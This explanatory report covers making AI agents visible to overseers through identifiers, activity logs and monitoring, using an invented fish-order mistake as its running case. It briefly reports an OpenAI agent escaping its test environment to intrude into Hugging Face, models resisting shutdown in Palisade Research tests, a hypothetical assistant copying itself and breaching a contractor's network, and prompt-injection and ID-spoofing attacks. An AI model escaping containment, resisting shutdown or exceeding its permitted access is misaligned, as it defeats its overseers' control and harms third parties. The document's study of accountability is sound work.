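# Making AI agents visible to overseers: identifiers, activity records and their costs

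## What is the proposal to make AI agents visible?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little human supervision. For example, an agent asked to book a holiday might search for options, compare prices, fill in forms and pay. Since late 2023, researchers have proposed that agents carry identifiers and leave records of what they do, so that regulators, investigators and the people who deal with agents can find out which agent did what, and for whom. This information is usually called visibility.

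An invented case shows the gap the researchers have in mind. The office manager of an events company asks an agent to order fish for a dinner. The agent finds an online wholesaler that sells on invoice, copies the wrong business's billing and delivery details from a web page, and sends the order. The next morning, a small restaurant receives 300 kilograms of fish and a bill for 4,000 euros. The owner rings the wholesaler, which has an order form, the time of the order, a throwaway email address and a network address belonging to a large cloud company. Neither the owner nor the wholesaler can tell from these which agent placed the order, who ran it or whose dinner it was for, and they may not even realise that an agent was involved.

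### Who can see what

Several parties nevertheless hold a piece of the story.

| Role | In the fish order | What it can already see |
|---|---|---|
| **User**: the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts | The events company, through its office manager | The instruction, and whatever summary the agent's app displays |
| **Developer**: whoever builds an AI system, by training the model or by writing the software around it | The laboratory that trained the model; the programmers of the app | Its own code and test results, and nothing of this order unless it also runs the agent or serves the model |
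| **Model provider**: a company that serves the underlying AI model, often to other businesses | A large AI company | The text that goes into the model and comes out of it, under the deployer's account |
| **Deployer**: the organisation that runs an agent and offers it to users | A start-up with a purchasing app | In principle all of the agent's inputs and outputs, and the user's account |
| **Service provider**: the operator of a website, tool or platform that an agent uses | The wholesaler | The order, its time and the network address |
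| **Counterparty**: any person, business or other agent that deals with an agent | The wholesaler again | Only what the agent sent |

Most of these roles come from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper notes that a deployer has access to inputs and outputs because it runs the agent, though it may choose not to collect or keep them to protect users' privacy. The restaurant has none of these roles. It never dealt with the agent, so it could not ask for identification, and it depends on whatever records the wholesaler kept.

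Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, trace the problem to this division of the evidence. The affected service has records of the harmful actions and the network traffic, but these identify neither the model provider nor the account behind the agent. The model provider has logs tied to accounts, but can't quickly use a complaint about fish to find the right session among all those running at the time. Their example is a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, by an OpenAI agent that had escaped from its closed test environment. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity inside one of its own evaluations. It became clear whose agent it was only when the two investigations were connected, because the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask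 it to step in.

Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers are hard to trace too, and that existing methods work for a single incident. Investigators combine platform records, payment trails and court orders until they reach someone. The paper's argument is that these methods can't keep up with a large number of incidents. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the US agency that processes them fell further behind although it handled a record number. Those figures concern software flaws, so they support the argument about agents only by analogy, but the fish order makes it plausible. A determined lawyer could probably follow the trail from the cloud company to the start-up to the events company, but nobody would pay for that over a bill of 4,000 euros.

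Chan and colleagues also use "deployer" for companies that serve only the underlying model, which users or other businesses then build into an agent. They argue for starting with deployers because deployers can already see what goes in and out. That is true of the start-up with the purchasing app, but the model provider sees less. It can see the calls to the model, but not the agent's tools, its actions on other companies' websites or any editing of the text on the way. Its customer account belongs to the start-up, not the events company. If the office manager had downloaded a model and run the agent on rented machines, there would be no separate deployer or model provider, and the cloud company would be the only outsider with any view of the agent's operation.

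### Visibility and the three measures

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. The "why" is best read as the purpose for which somebody uses the agent. Understanding why a model produced one output and not another is a separate matter, called explainability. With a full record of the fish order, an investigator could see that the agent opened the wrong page and copied an address from it, but might still not know why the model took that page for the right one.

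Transparency is closer in meaning to visibility. The same authors treat the two as near synonyms, and preferred "visibility" because they thought it somewhat more common among regulators. It is still useful to distinguish them, because a company can publish its model's training data and safety tests, which most people would call transparency, without anyone learning which agent placed a particular order.

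The proposals consist of three measures. An agent identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction and, in its specific form, which instance it is. An instance is one running agent, corresponding roughly to one user and one history of interaction. If the order had carried such an identifier, the wholesaler could have quoted it to the start-up, which could have stopped the agent and told the office manager. Real-time monitoring is automated checking of an agent's activity as it happens. For instance, the start-up's software might hold every order above 1,000 euros until the user confirms it. An activity record, or log, stores an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, so that someone can later work out where the wrong address came from.

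Monitoring need not store anything, which is a large part of its appeal to businesses that worry about their secrets. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app's filter that deletes abusive messages on the spot without keeping everyone's chats. But monitoring catches only what a program can recognise as wrong at that moment, and an order for fish, to a restaurant, at a normal price, looks like ordinary business. An activity record would be more useful in this case, provided that the identifier can be used to match the wholesaler's complaint to the start-up's log.

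### Signatures, hashes and access tokens

Anyone can copy an identifier, because it is just text. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that an attacker could mimic a request that merely includes an AI system's name. They and others suggest remedies that borrow from ordinary internet security.

A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the message is true. The start-up keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If one digit of the order is changed, the check fails. The wholesaler still needs reason to believe that the public key belongs to the start-up. On the web, organisations known as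 certificate authorities vouch for who owns a key. Chan, in a summary also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, gives the example of a bank that demands a signature identifying the agent before it grants access.

A hash is a short string, perhaps 64 characters long, that a public formula computes from a file of any length, such as a month of activity records. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. If the formula is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. So if the start-up gives an outsider the hash of its records, it can't change them later without the outsider being able to detect it. An outsider can't tell from the hash whether the start-up left something out before computing it.

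An access token is a string that a service accepts in place of a password. The office manager might log in to the wholesaler's site and permit the agent to place orders. The site then issues a token, which the agent's software sends with every request. OAuth is a widely used standard for this. Like a hotel key card, a token gives whoever holds it limited access for a limited time, so the main worry is theft. In September the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers. But tokens make poor identifiers for agents. Chan, Kolt and colleagues observe that a token usually stands for a user or a device and does not let anyone recognise the same agent at a different service.

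### From a white paper to standards work

The idea of giving AI agents identifiers appeared in 2023 as one of many suggestions in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper imagines a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The parties are all known, but the model's developer, the deployer, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. The paper proposes agreeing on good practices by which to judge them, and the principle that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. For cases where prevention fails, it suggests giving each agent instance a unique identifier, comparable to a business registration, so that the agent could at least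 be traced to its user. Identification would remain optional in many circumstances, but a bank or another party to a high-stakes dealing could insist on it.

The white paper also proposes a ledger of the agent's actions and a second AI system that checks the first, so it outlines all three measures. In January 2024 Chan and colleagues mainly changed whom the measures serve. The white paper's ledger lets the user see what the agent has done. In *Visibility into AI Agents* deployers and service providers keep the records, and investigators, researchers and regulators may need them as well. The paper also discusses agents that people run for themselves, and suggests that cloud companies and service providers could make the measures a condition of access. In June 2024 *IDs for AI Systems* focused on identifiers alone, describing what an identifier for a single instance might contain and how a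 recipient could check it.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) extends the argument to legal scholarship. It makes visibility one of three principles for governing agents, alongside liability and what Kolt calls inclusivity, meaning that agents should serve a wider range of interests than their user's alone. Kolt argues that visibility helps people spot problems, intervene and judge whether the rules are working. He adds that agents have an advantage over human representatives here, because their designers can make them write detailed records automatically. His notion of visibility is broader than that of the 2024 papers, because it includes how companies develop agents and would give outside auditors more access to the underlying models. Kolt also co-wrote both of those papers, so his article extends the same group's thinking and is not independent confirmation of it.

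None of these authors wants to make identifiers and records compulsory for all agents immediately. Shavit and colleagues list questions that need answers before the practices can become formal rules. Chan and colleagues say they are not advocating immediate implementation, and see voluntary standards as a way to learn where the measures are worth having. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends "limited experimentation", chiefly where agents move money or contact people. It also discusses government mandates for certain highly consequential services, but would still admit agents without an identifier, perhaps with a cap on the number of requests. Kolt shows the most urgency, calling visibility a priority for developers and regulators and urging them to act soon.

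Some of this caution dates from a time when, as Chan and colleagues wrote, agents sometimes struggled with even simple tasks. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that this is no longer true. But their main reasons for going slowly were the risks to privacy and the power the measures would give a few companies and governments, and those concerns still apply now that agents are more capable.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists identifiers for individual instances and records of the whole chain of execution as "foundational" controls, and notes that one standard, AIUC-1, already requires such records. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST outlined a project to apply existing identity standards, such as OAuth, to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked the public how to tie an agent's actions to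 a human authorisation and how to protect its logs from tampering. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice of a conference session held in November. The demonstration project was still being planned at that point. By then, Fisher (2026) had argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) had discussed principles for building one in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

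The NIST project starts inside companies, where the organisation that runs the agents also controls much of what they use. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources from this first effort, but may include public-facing agents later. To the wholesaler, the agent that ordered the fish was an external agent from an unknown source.

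## Why would regulators need information about how agents are used?

The restaurant owner wants to find one agent, but a regulator who heard about the fish would ask how often agents place wrong orders, in which trades, and whether a new rule would prevent it. Chan and colleagues argue that governments need information about agents in use to answer such questions. They reason that the harm an agent does depends on how people deploy it, and tests before release can't show that. Rules written without information about use are therefore likely to miss the harms they are meant to prevent.

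### From deployment to rules

Two agents can run on the same model even though one can only read a calendar and the other can send money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) attributes an agent's tendency to misbehave to its model, and its ability to do damage to its tools. If the start-up's purchasing app had only been able to draft orders, the wrong address would have been just an error in a draft on the office manager's screen.

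Companies test their models before release in settings they choose, but deployers and users then train the models further, connect them to tools and write software around them. Tests before release also can't show how new and experienced users differ in the way they oversee an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured this for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking every step.

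Information about how agents are used can help legislatures write sensible rules. A legislature might, for example, require a person to approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic argues that such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer, because experienced users supervise differently. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its figures don't show whether users interrupted agents early enough to prevent damage. But without such figures, a legislature would have to guess how people supervise their agents.

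Regulators need much less information for some rules. A law that makes deployers pay for goods their agents order by mistake would work the same way whether agents make a hundred such mistakes a year or a million. Usage data matter most for rules that target certain uses or require a particular safeguard.

### Five risks and what regulators would need to know

Chan and colleagues describe five groups of risks from agents, and each calls for different information.

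| Risk | How harm could arise | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | An agent carries out a complex fraud, or helps design a weapon, for someone who lacks the expertise | How people use agents and which outside systems the agents deal with; after a harm, who the user was |
| **Overreliance** | People give agents legal or financial work that they can't check themselves, or a public service comes to depend on agents that then fail | How far people and institutions rely on agents, and whether the agents are good enough to justify it |
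| **Delayed and diffuse impacts** | An agent that hires staff is biased, which becomes apparent only from many companies' hiring over a long period | Long-term figures on use across many fields |
| **Multi-agent risks** | Agents react to one another and spiral, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, or many agents share one model's flaw | How groups of agents interact, and which components they have in common |
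| **Sub-agents** | An agent starts other agents, which malfunction or carry on after someone stops the first one | How often agents start others, and what those others do |

Much of the information regulators need is statistical. A regulator worried about bias in hiring needs data on thousands of decisions, and one user's name would add almost nothing. Catching a fraudster or stopping all the sub-agents of a faulty agent, however, requires details about particular agents. Chan and colleagues note that identifiers could also feed statistics, but so could surveys, which would intrude less on privacy. The general need to know how people use agents is therefore a stronger reason to collect statistics than to put an identifier on every agent.

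Existing regulators may also each see only part of how agents are used. As Chan and colleagues point out, a single agent might provide both financial and legal services, which different agencies usually oversee.

Kolt also argues that information about agents helps show whether a rule is working and establish what caused a loss before anyone has to pay for it. He predicts that consumers will hesitate to trust agents with important tasks if they lack this information. He calls today's agents black boxes, both because researchers can't yet explain how the underlying models work and because outsiders know little about how companies design and test the agents. Companies could fix the second problem by publishing more, even while the first remains unsolved.

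### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outsider can find out about AI agents. From 95 candidates, they chose 30 agents that were open to the public, could handle general tasks with limited supervision, and were prominent, for example because many people searched for them or the developer was worth at least a billion dollars. For each agent, they tried to fill in 45 fields from public documents, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

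The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and 135 of those were among the 240 fields about safety. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own safety report. Reports on the underlying model can't replace these, because they leave out the tools and settings that much of the harm depends on. Disclosure varied widely between companies. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the products of Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one.

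Few of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied were easy to recognise. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven had published stable technical details, such as network addresses, by which a website could recognise them. Six looked to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests with a cryptographic signature that the recipient could check.

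An empty field in the index means that the researchers found no public information, and a company may have run tests without publishing them. The index also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally, and it is now almost a year old. Its larger limitation for a regulator is that it has no information about how people use the products it describes.

### What people do with agents

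The companies that serve the models can best see how agents are used. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models. A tool call is a single request by an agent to use a tool, such as a file editor or an email program. Nearly half the calls concerned software engineering, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

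Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these figures. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Anthropic couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. It also couldn't reliably link separate calls into one agent's session, so it saw individual actions without the task they belonged to. Anthropic can see whole sessions in its own product, and its later study covered about 400,000 of them, from some 235,000 people. But that product is mainly for programming, so those sessions reveal little about agents that do other work, such as buying fish.

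Agent use is changing quickly. According to OpenAI's figures in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), weekly users of Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work, increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% about half a year later. An automated classifier estimated these times from a sample of 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners allow OpenAI to train on their data. The sample therefore excludes business customers and anyone who opted out, whose work may well be the most sensitive.

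This growth fits poorly with Kolt's prediction that consumers would hesitate, since most companies disclose so little. The prediction could still be right, because most of the work is still programming, where people can check the result by running it. Programming's share may soon fall, because Johnston and colleagues found the fastest growth among people who are not software developers. A rule based on how agents were used in early 2026 could already be out of date.

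Stein's method doesn't depend on any model provider. He collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. He divided them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something, for example by sending an email or a payment. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the last group's share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. The number of packages with a payment tool rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

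Downloads don't measure use directly, however. Stein had download counts for only about a fifth of the packages, and he assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool inside. He also missed tools that companies build for themselves. Downloads of general-purpose tools are even harder to interpret, because someone who downloads a browser tool might use it to read the news or to buy food. Stein acknowledges that his method will reveal less as agents shift to such tools or write their own.

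Surveys can reach companies that these data don't cover. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews with people who build or run agents. According to Stein, 68% of the deployers in that survey let their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervened. But the answers are self-reported, and only 35 respondents said how many users they had. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Google analysed 15 million conversations with its AI products. This is the largest sample, but a count of conversations doesn't show what agents did.

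The studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Stein all show that software work dominates agent use. They count different things, so nobody can combine their figures to estimate how many agents are placing orders or giving legal advice. They are most useful for assessing overreliance, because they show which fields are adopting agents, though not whether the agents are trustworthy. They show very little about how agents from different companies affect one another, because each provider sees only its own traffic. None of them measures harm. To judge whether 500 reports of wrong orders is a lot, a regulator needs to know how many orders agents placed, and nobody can currently supply that number.

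### Does a duty to report need evidence first?

A duty to report how people use agents is itself a rule, and it would burden companies and reduce users' privacy. Anyone who wants rules based on evidence therefore faces the awkward question of what evidence would justify it.

This problem is less serious because companies can report some information without reporting everything, and a good deal of evidence is easy to collect. Anthropic learned much from a small sample of its traffic. Stein developed his monitor of public tools in a trial with the Bank of England, using data that were already public. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments begin by collecting public reports of harm, then ask companies for particular figures and check whether these prove useful. It cites Britain's Office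 for National Statistics, which receives combined data from payment companies, as a model for voluntary reporting. Governments can use what they learn at each step to decide whether the next is worthwhile.

Voluntary reporting and sampling cost little, but both leave gaps, which matter most for the worst harms. Stein and colleagues warn that voluntary reporting depends on goodwill, so the companies that answer may not be typical. The 30 inquiries for the AI Agent Index drew only four substantive replies, which supports this concern. Sampling works well for common uses but badly for rare ones. Anthropic's analysis automatically drops any group of actions that too few customers perform, so a fraud run by three customers would not appear.

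Some compulsion may therefore be necessary, but it can be mild. A 2017 British law already lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys. An annual survey on the use of agents would cost far less than a record of every agent's actions, so it would need less evidence to justify it. The reply to the charge of circularity works for modest demands like this one, but it does not justify a general duty to identify and log agents. The evidence for that duty would have to come from the earlier steps.

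### Seeing without power

Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without Knowing*, an article on the limits of transparency about algorithms, that transparency can be disconnected from power. People may see a harm clearly and still have no way to make anyone stop it, and better data wouldn't change that.

Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, four could run on their own with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all the agents at once. Control over an agent is also often divided. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers set up their own agents with a product called Breeze. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with these agents, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. A regulator who discovered a fault in such an agent might find that neither HubSpot nor the customer could fix it alone.

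Experience in other industries suggests that monitoring is most effective when someone has to act on it. Stein and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors the effects of medicines after they go on sale and can add a warning or withdraw a product. Incident reports in health care work best when standard corrective actions follow. Transport accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, possibly because poorer countries have less money to carry out the investigators' recommendations.

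A regulator of agents would need similar powers. Chan and colleagues imagine one that receives reports of an agent running financial scams, uses the agent's identifier to find its deployer, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. This works only if the deployer can stop the agent and has reason to comply, which is why Kolt pairs visibility with liability. If someone runs an agent on their own machine, there may be no deployer for the regulator to contact.

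Still, information can help people gain power. Stein and colleagues note that outside organisations have used public data to press for enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. But those organisations had a law to invoke, and the time and expertise to analyse the data.

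## How would an identifier for one running agent work?

To stop one faulty agent, people need to be able to specify which agent they mean. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues describe an ID as having an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. The attributes are information about that instance or a larger group it belongs to, and the ID can either include them or link to them.

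They suggest the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier` for the string. All instances of a system share the part before the colon, and the part after it is unique to each instance. A system here means a model together with the software that runs it, so the system identifier should change if the start-up put a newer model behind its purchasing app, even if the app looked the same to its users.

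### An ID for the fish order

If the start-up had given its agents such IDs, the one on the fish order might have looked like this.

| Field | Content | Use to the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| **System identifier** | `purchasing-app-4.2` | Shows which app and version placed the order, in case many orders go wrong |
| **Instance identifier** | `9c41e7` | Singles out the agent that was working on this dinner |
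| **Deployer** | The start-up's name and an address for complaints | Shows whom to ring |
| **System card** | A link to a document on the app's tests and known weaknesses | Helps in deciding whether to accept large orders from it |
| **Incidents** | A link to a list of the app's past failures | Shows whether wrong addresses are a known fault |
| **Related instances** | The IDs of any agents that started this one, or that it started | Shows whether other agents had a part in the order |
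| **Underlying model** | A link to the model provider's own ID for the model | Shows who else may hold records |
| **User** | Left out | None directly, but the start-up can match the identifier to an account |

Chan and colleagues tentatively recommend that an identifier include only the system card, the incidents and the links between related instances. They would add a user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system operates critical infrastructure. The list of incidents might cover this instance, all of one user's agents, or every version of the app. An agent that runs for months could build up a record worth checking, but one that exists for ten minutes has hardly any history, so the wholesaler would learn more from the app's record.

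The agent's software would send the ID as text with each request. Chan and colleagues add that a service that receives an ID should pass it on to the people the agent affects. For example, a bank might show it to the recipient of a payment. The wholesaler could print it on the delivery note, where the restaurant would see it.

### Why existing labels don't do the job

Several familiar tools carry some of this information, but none identifies a single agent across every service it uses. Access tokens differ between services. A user account distinguishes the office manager's agents from other people's, but it doesn't distinguish the agent that ordered the fish from the one that booked the band.

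A watermark is a hidden signal in a text or image which shows that an AI system made it. It doesn't normally show which system, and there is little room to hide one in an order that consists of a product code and an address. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, can at best show that a visitor isn't human. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites might let agents skip the puzzle in exchange for an ID. A system card covers every instance of a system, so it can't help anyone find the instance that went wrong.

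An identifier for one running agent would work like the number on an aircraft's tail. That number identifies one particular Boeing 747, so an airline can look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history and combine it with what it knows about 747s in general. Serial numbers similarly let a manufacturer recall one faulty batch of a consumer product.

The comparison has limits, because nobody can copy an aircraft overnight or merge two into one. An ID for software is also much easier to put on the wrong object. Scientists already have this problem with ORCIDs, numbers that each stand for one researcher. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably check whether an ORCID belongs to the person who claims it.

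### When can a recipient trust an ID?

The wholesaler would need the ID to have arrived unaltered, the start-up to have created it, and the agent that placed the order to be the one it belongs to. The wholesaler would also need to trust the start-up. An attacker could undermine the three technical conditions in different ways, and Chan and colleagues match each attack with an existing defence.

- **Tampering** means changing an ID on its way to the recipient, for instance to hide that an app has a bad record. The usual defence is TLS, the protocol that protects connections to most websites, which lets the recipient's software detect any change in transit.
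- **ID spoofing** means making up an ID and naming somebody else as its author. The start-up can prevent this by signing its IDs, provided that a trusted organisation vouches for its public key.
- **Instance spoofing** means copying a genuine ID and attaching it to a different agent. Signing the ID doesn't help by itself, because the start-up really did sign it. The defence is to bind the ID to a particular message, so that a copy on any other message fails the check.

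To bind the ID to the order, Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements about origin to images and other content. The start-up could sign the ID and the text of the order together. An attacker could still resend the whole order, and the wholesaler might deliver the fish twice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, describes a design that deals with this by having the agent's software sign the destination, the time and a single-use number with every request. Someone who intercepts one request can't make another without the private key.

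Chan and colleagues call IDs verifiable if they withstand all three attacks. Without that protection, a fraudster's agent could use an innocent person's ID, and the victim might lack the expertise to show what had happened. The researchers therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

A verifiable ID can still be inaccurate. The start-up might sign an ID that links to an old system card, and the ID would still pass every check. Chan and colleagues found that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the first release. Regular audits could catch such mistakes.

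An ID can also be accurate and verifiable while the agent does the wrong thing. Otsuka and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a text that an agent reads. The agent then works for the attacker, but its credentials remain valid. The fish order involved no attack, and a perfect ID would still have accompanied the wrong address.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted outsider could search a running agent's history for planted instructions and, if it finds none, add a certificate to the agent's ID. The outsider would see everything the agent had read and written, which would be a serious loss of privacy. The certificate also couldn't cover anything the agent read afterward.

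### What counts as one agent?

A user can reopen, copy, combine or retrain an agent, so it is harder to define as a single thing than an aircraft is. Chan and colleagues chose the instance, roughly one chat, as the unit to identify because an agent's past affects what it does later. If an agent picked up a wrong address this morning, that is a reason to check its orders this afternoon, but not to distrust another user's agent on the same app.

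Their rules for particular cases follow from this choice.

| What happens | Which ID to give |
|---|---|
| **A user starts a new chat** | A new instance identifier |
| **A user reopens a saved chat** | The old ID, or a new one that links to it |
| **A user has the agent redo an answer and continues from both versions** | A separate ID for each branch, with links to the original |
| **Somebody copies a chat's history into another user's agent** | A new ID for the copy, with a link to the original |
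| **Several instances form a composite, a new system that combines their work** | A new ID with links to those of its parts, which may also continue separately |
| **A user fine-tunes a system, that is, trains its model further** | A new system identifier that links to the old one |
| **Two users start identical copies with no shared history** | The same system identifier and different instance identifiers |

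Linking IDs makes it less important to define exactly where one agent ends and another begins. If somebody copies the office manager's chat, the deployer could treat the copy as a new agent or as a continuation of the old one. Either way, an investigator could find the morning's mistake as long as the IDs are linked.

The harder problem is that a deployer can apply the rules only to events it can see. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat, and the start-up's software will register a new agent with a clean record. A user can also write a program that combines the answers of two agents without telling either deployer. Chan and colleagues mention that a deployer could search for copied conversations by comparing a user's inputs, but consider this too invasive except where the stakes are high.

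They also acknowledge that treating each chat as a separate instance doesn't account for memory. Suppose the purchasing app saves the restaurant's address in a memory that all of the office manager's agents use. The mistake could then reappear in next month's order for wine, and under these rules nothing would link the two agents' IDs.

### Registering an owner instead of counting agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats the problem as a legal one. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and work with a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the police arrive, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist. The story could involve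 one agent, 18 or several dozen, depending on whether we count shared goals, copies or models.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out an agent with stable goals of its own, so that the law could deter the agent itself, for example by taking away its money. They class the IDs that Chan and colleagues propose as a way to establish thin identity only.

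They explain the thick problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame whenever Betty does something wrong, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no penalty will deter Betty. But if the twins care only that one of them succeeds, the law has to treat them as one person, or one will accept the punishment while the other carries on. Copies of an AI model might resemble either pair of twins, and outsiders can't easily tell which, because similar behaviour can serve different goals.

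The distinction may affect how models behave. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a safety group, in which some models resisted shutdown. The resistance increased when the researchers told a model that the machine held its only copy. This suggests that those models might behave differently if they knew that other copies would survive, though a reaction to one sentence in a test is weak evidence of stable goals.

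One proposed solution is a new legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". A human owner registers it publicly, and it can hold money, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager receives the A-corp's private key and issues tokens that give other agents limited permissions. One agent might be allowed to read network settings, and another to spend up to 100 dollars. A bank would check that a token is genuine and covers the payment, without having to decide whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's. After an incident, investigators could trace the token to the A-corp and its owner.

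This is a good answer to the thin problem, because it is clearer who owns a company than how many copies exist. For the thick problem, Arbel and colleagues rely on competition. They reason that agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp will share control only with agents that share their goals, and badly run A-corps will go broke. That is a forecast about an economy that doesn't exist yet, and it is much less certain than the answer to the thin problem.

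An A-corp wouldn't replace instance identifiers either. The restaurant owner would have somebody to sue even after the agent had gone, but the start-up would still need the identifier to find the right session and repair the fault. The A-corp's owner would also normally be liable only up to what the A-corp is worth. If it held 50 euros, then to recover more, the restaurant would have to persuade a court that the A-corp's owner had given it too little money for its business. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption won't be enough, so the scheme would need new legislation.

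### Can anyone stop an agent from sharing its identity?

IDs and A-corps both depend on private keys, which people can copy. If someone copies an agent's key, instructions and model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), the copy will pass every check that the original does. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce one identity per instance without binding each identity to hardware. A secure chip can keep the key from leaving a machine and supply attestation, which is signed evidence of the software running there. This makes copying more expensive, but they note that an operator can still replicate the setup on other machines.

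How much copying matters depends on what the ID is for. If two copies of the purchasing agent share an ID, a complaint about either will still reach the start-up, though its staff may struggle to work out which copy made the mistake. Copying does far more damage when people rely on the number of votes or reviews, because one person could use hundreds of agents to vote in an online poll or praise a business. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and giving every copy its own valid ID would not prevent it.

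In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose tying an agent's identity to a key, a hash of its model, measurements of its behaviour over time and a signed authorisation from a human owner. If an operator secretly replaced the model with a worse one, the change should show up in the hash or the behaviour. But identical copies have the same hash and should behave much alike, so the key is still what distinguishes them. The scheme also omits secure hardware, the main obstacle to copying the key, so that it can run on ordinary machines.

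### What exists in 2026

The most advanced system on the open web identifies operators. It comes from the Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The group's proposal for signed traffic, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), is still a draft. In August it replaced an earlier version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, which Meunier and Major (2026) had submitted as individuals.

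Under the draft, an operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own website. Its software signs each request and adds a line showing where the keys are. The receiving site fetches the key and checks the signature. The site can then establish which service sent the request, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). Thousands of agents could use the same key, so the wholesaler couldn't have told from the signature alone which of the start-up's agents ordered the fish.

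Adoption has begun but remains patchy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta started signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October without announcing it. At the end of the month, few of the agent's requests were signed.

Websites also need to know which customer is behind a shared agent, or they can only block all of an operator's users or none. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on a single account. This is closer to what the wholesaler needs, but it identifies an account, not an instance. The office manager's fish agent and wine agent could carry the same ID, which would also make the user easier to track.

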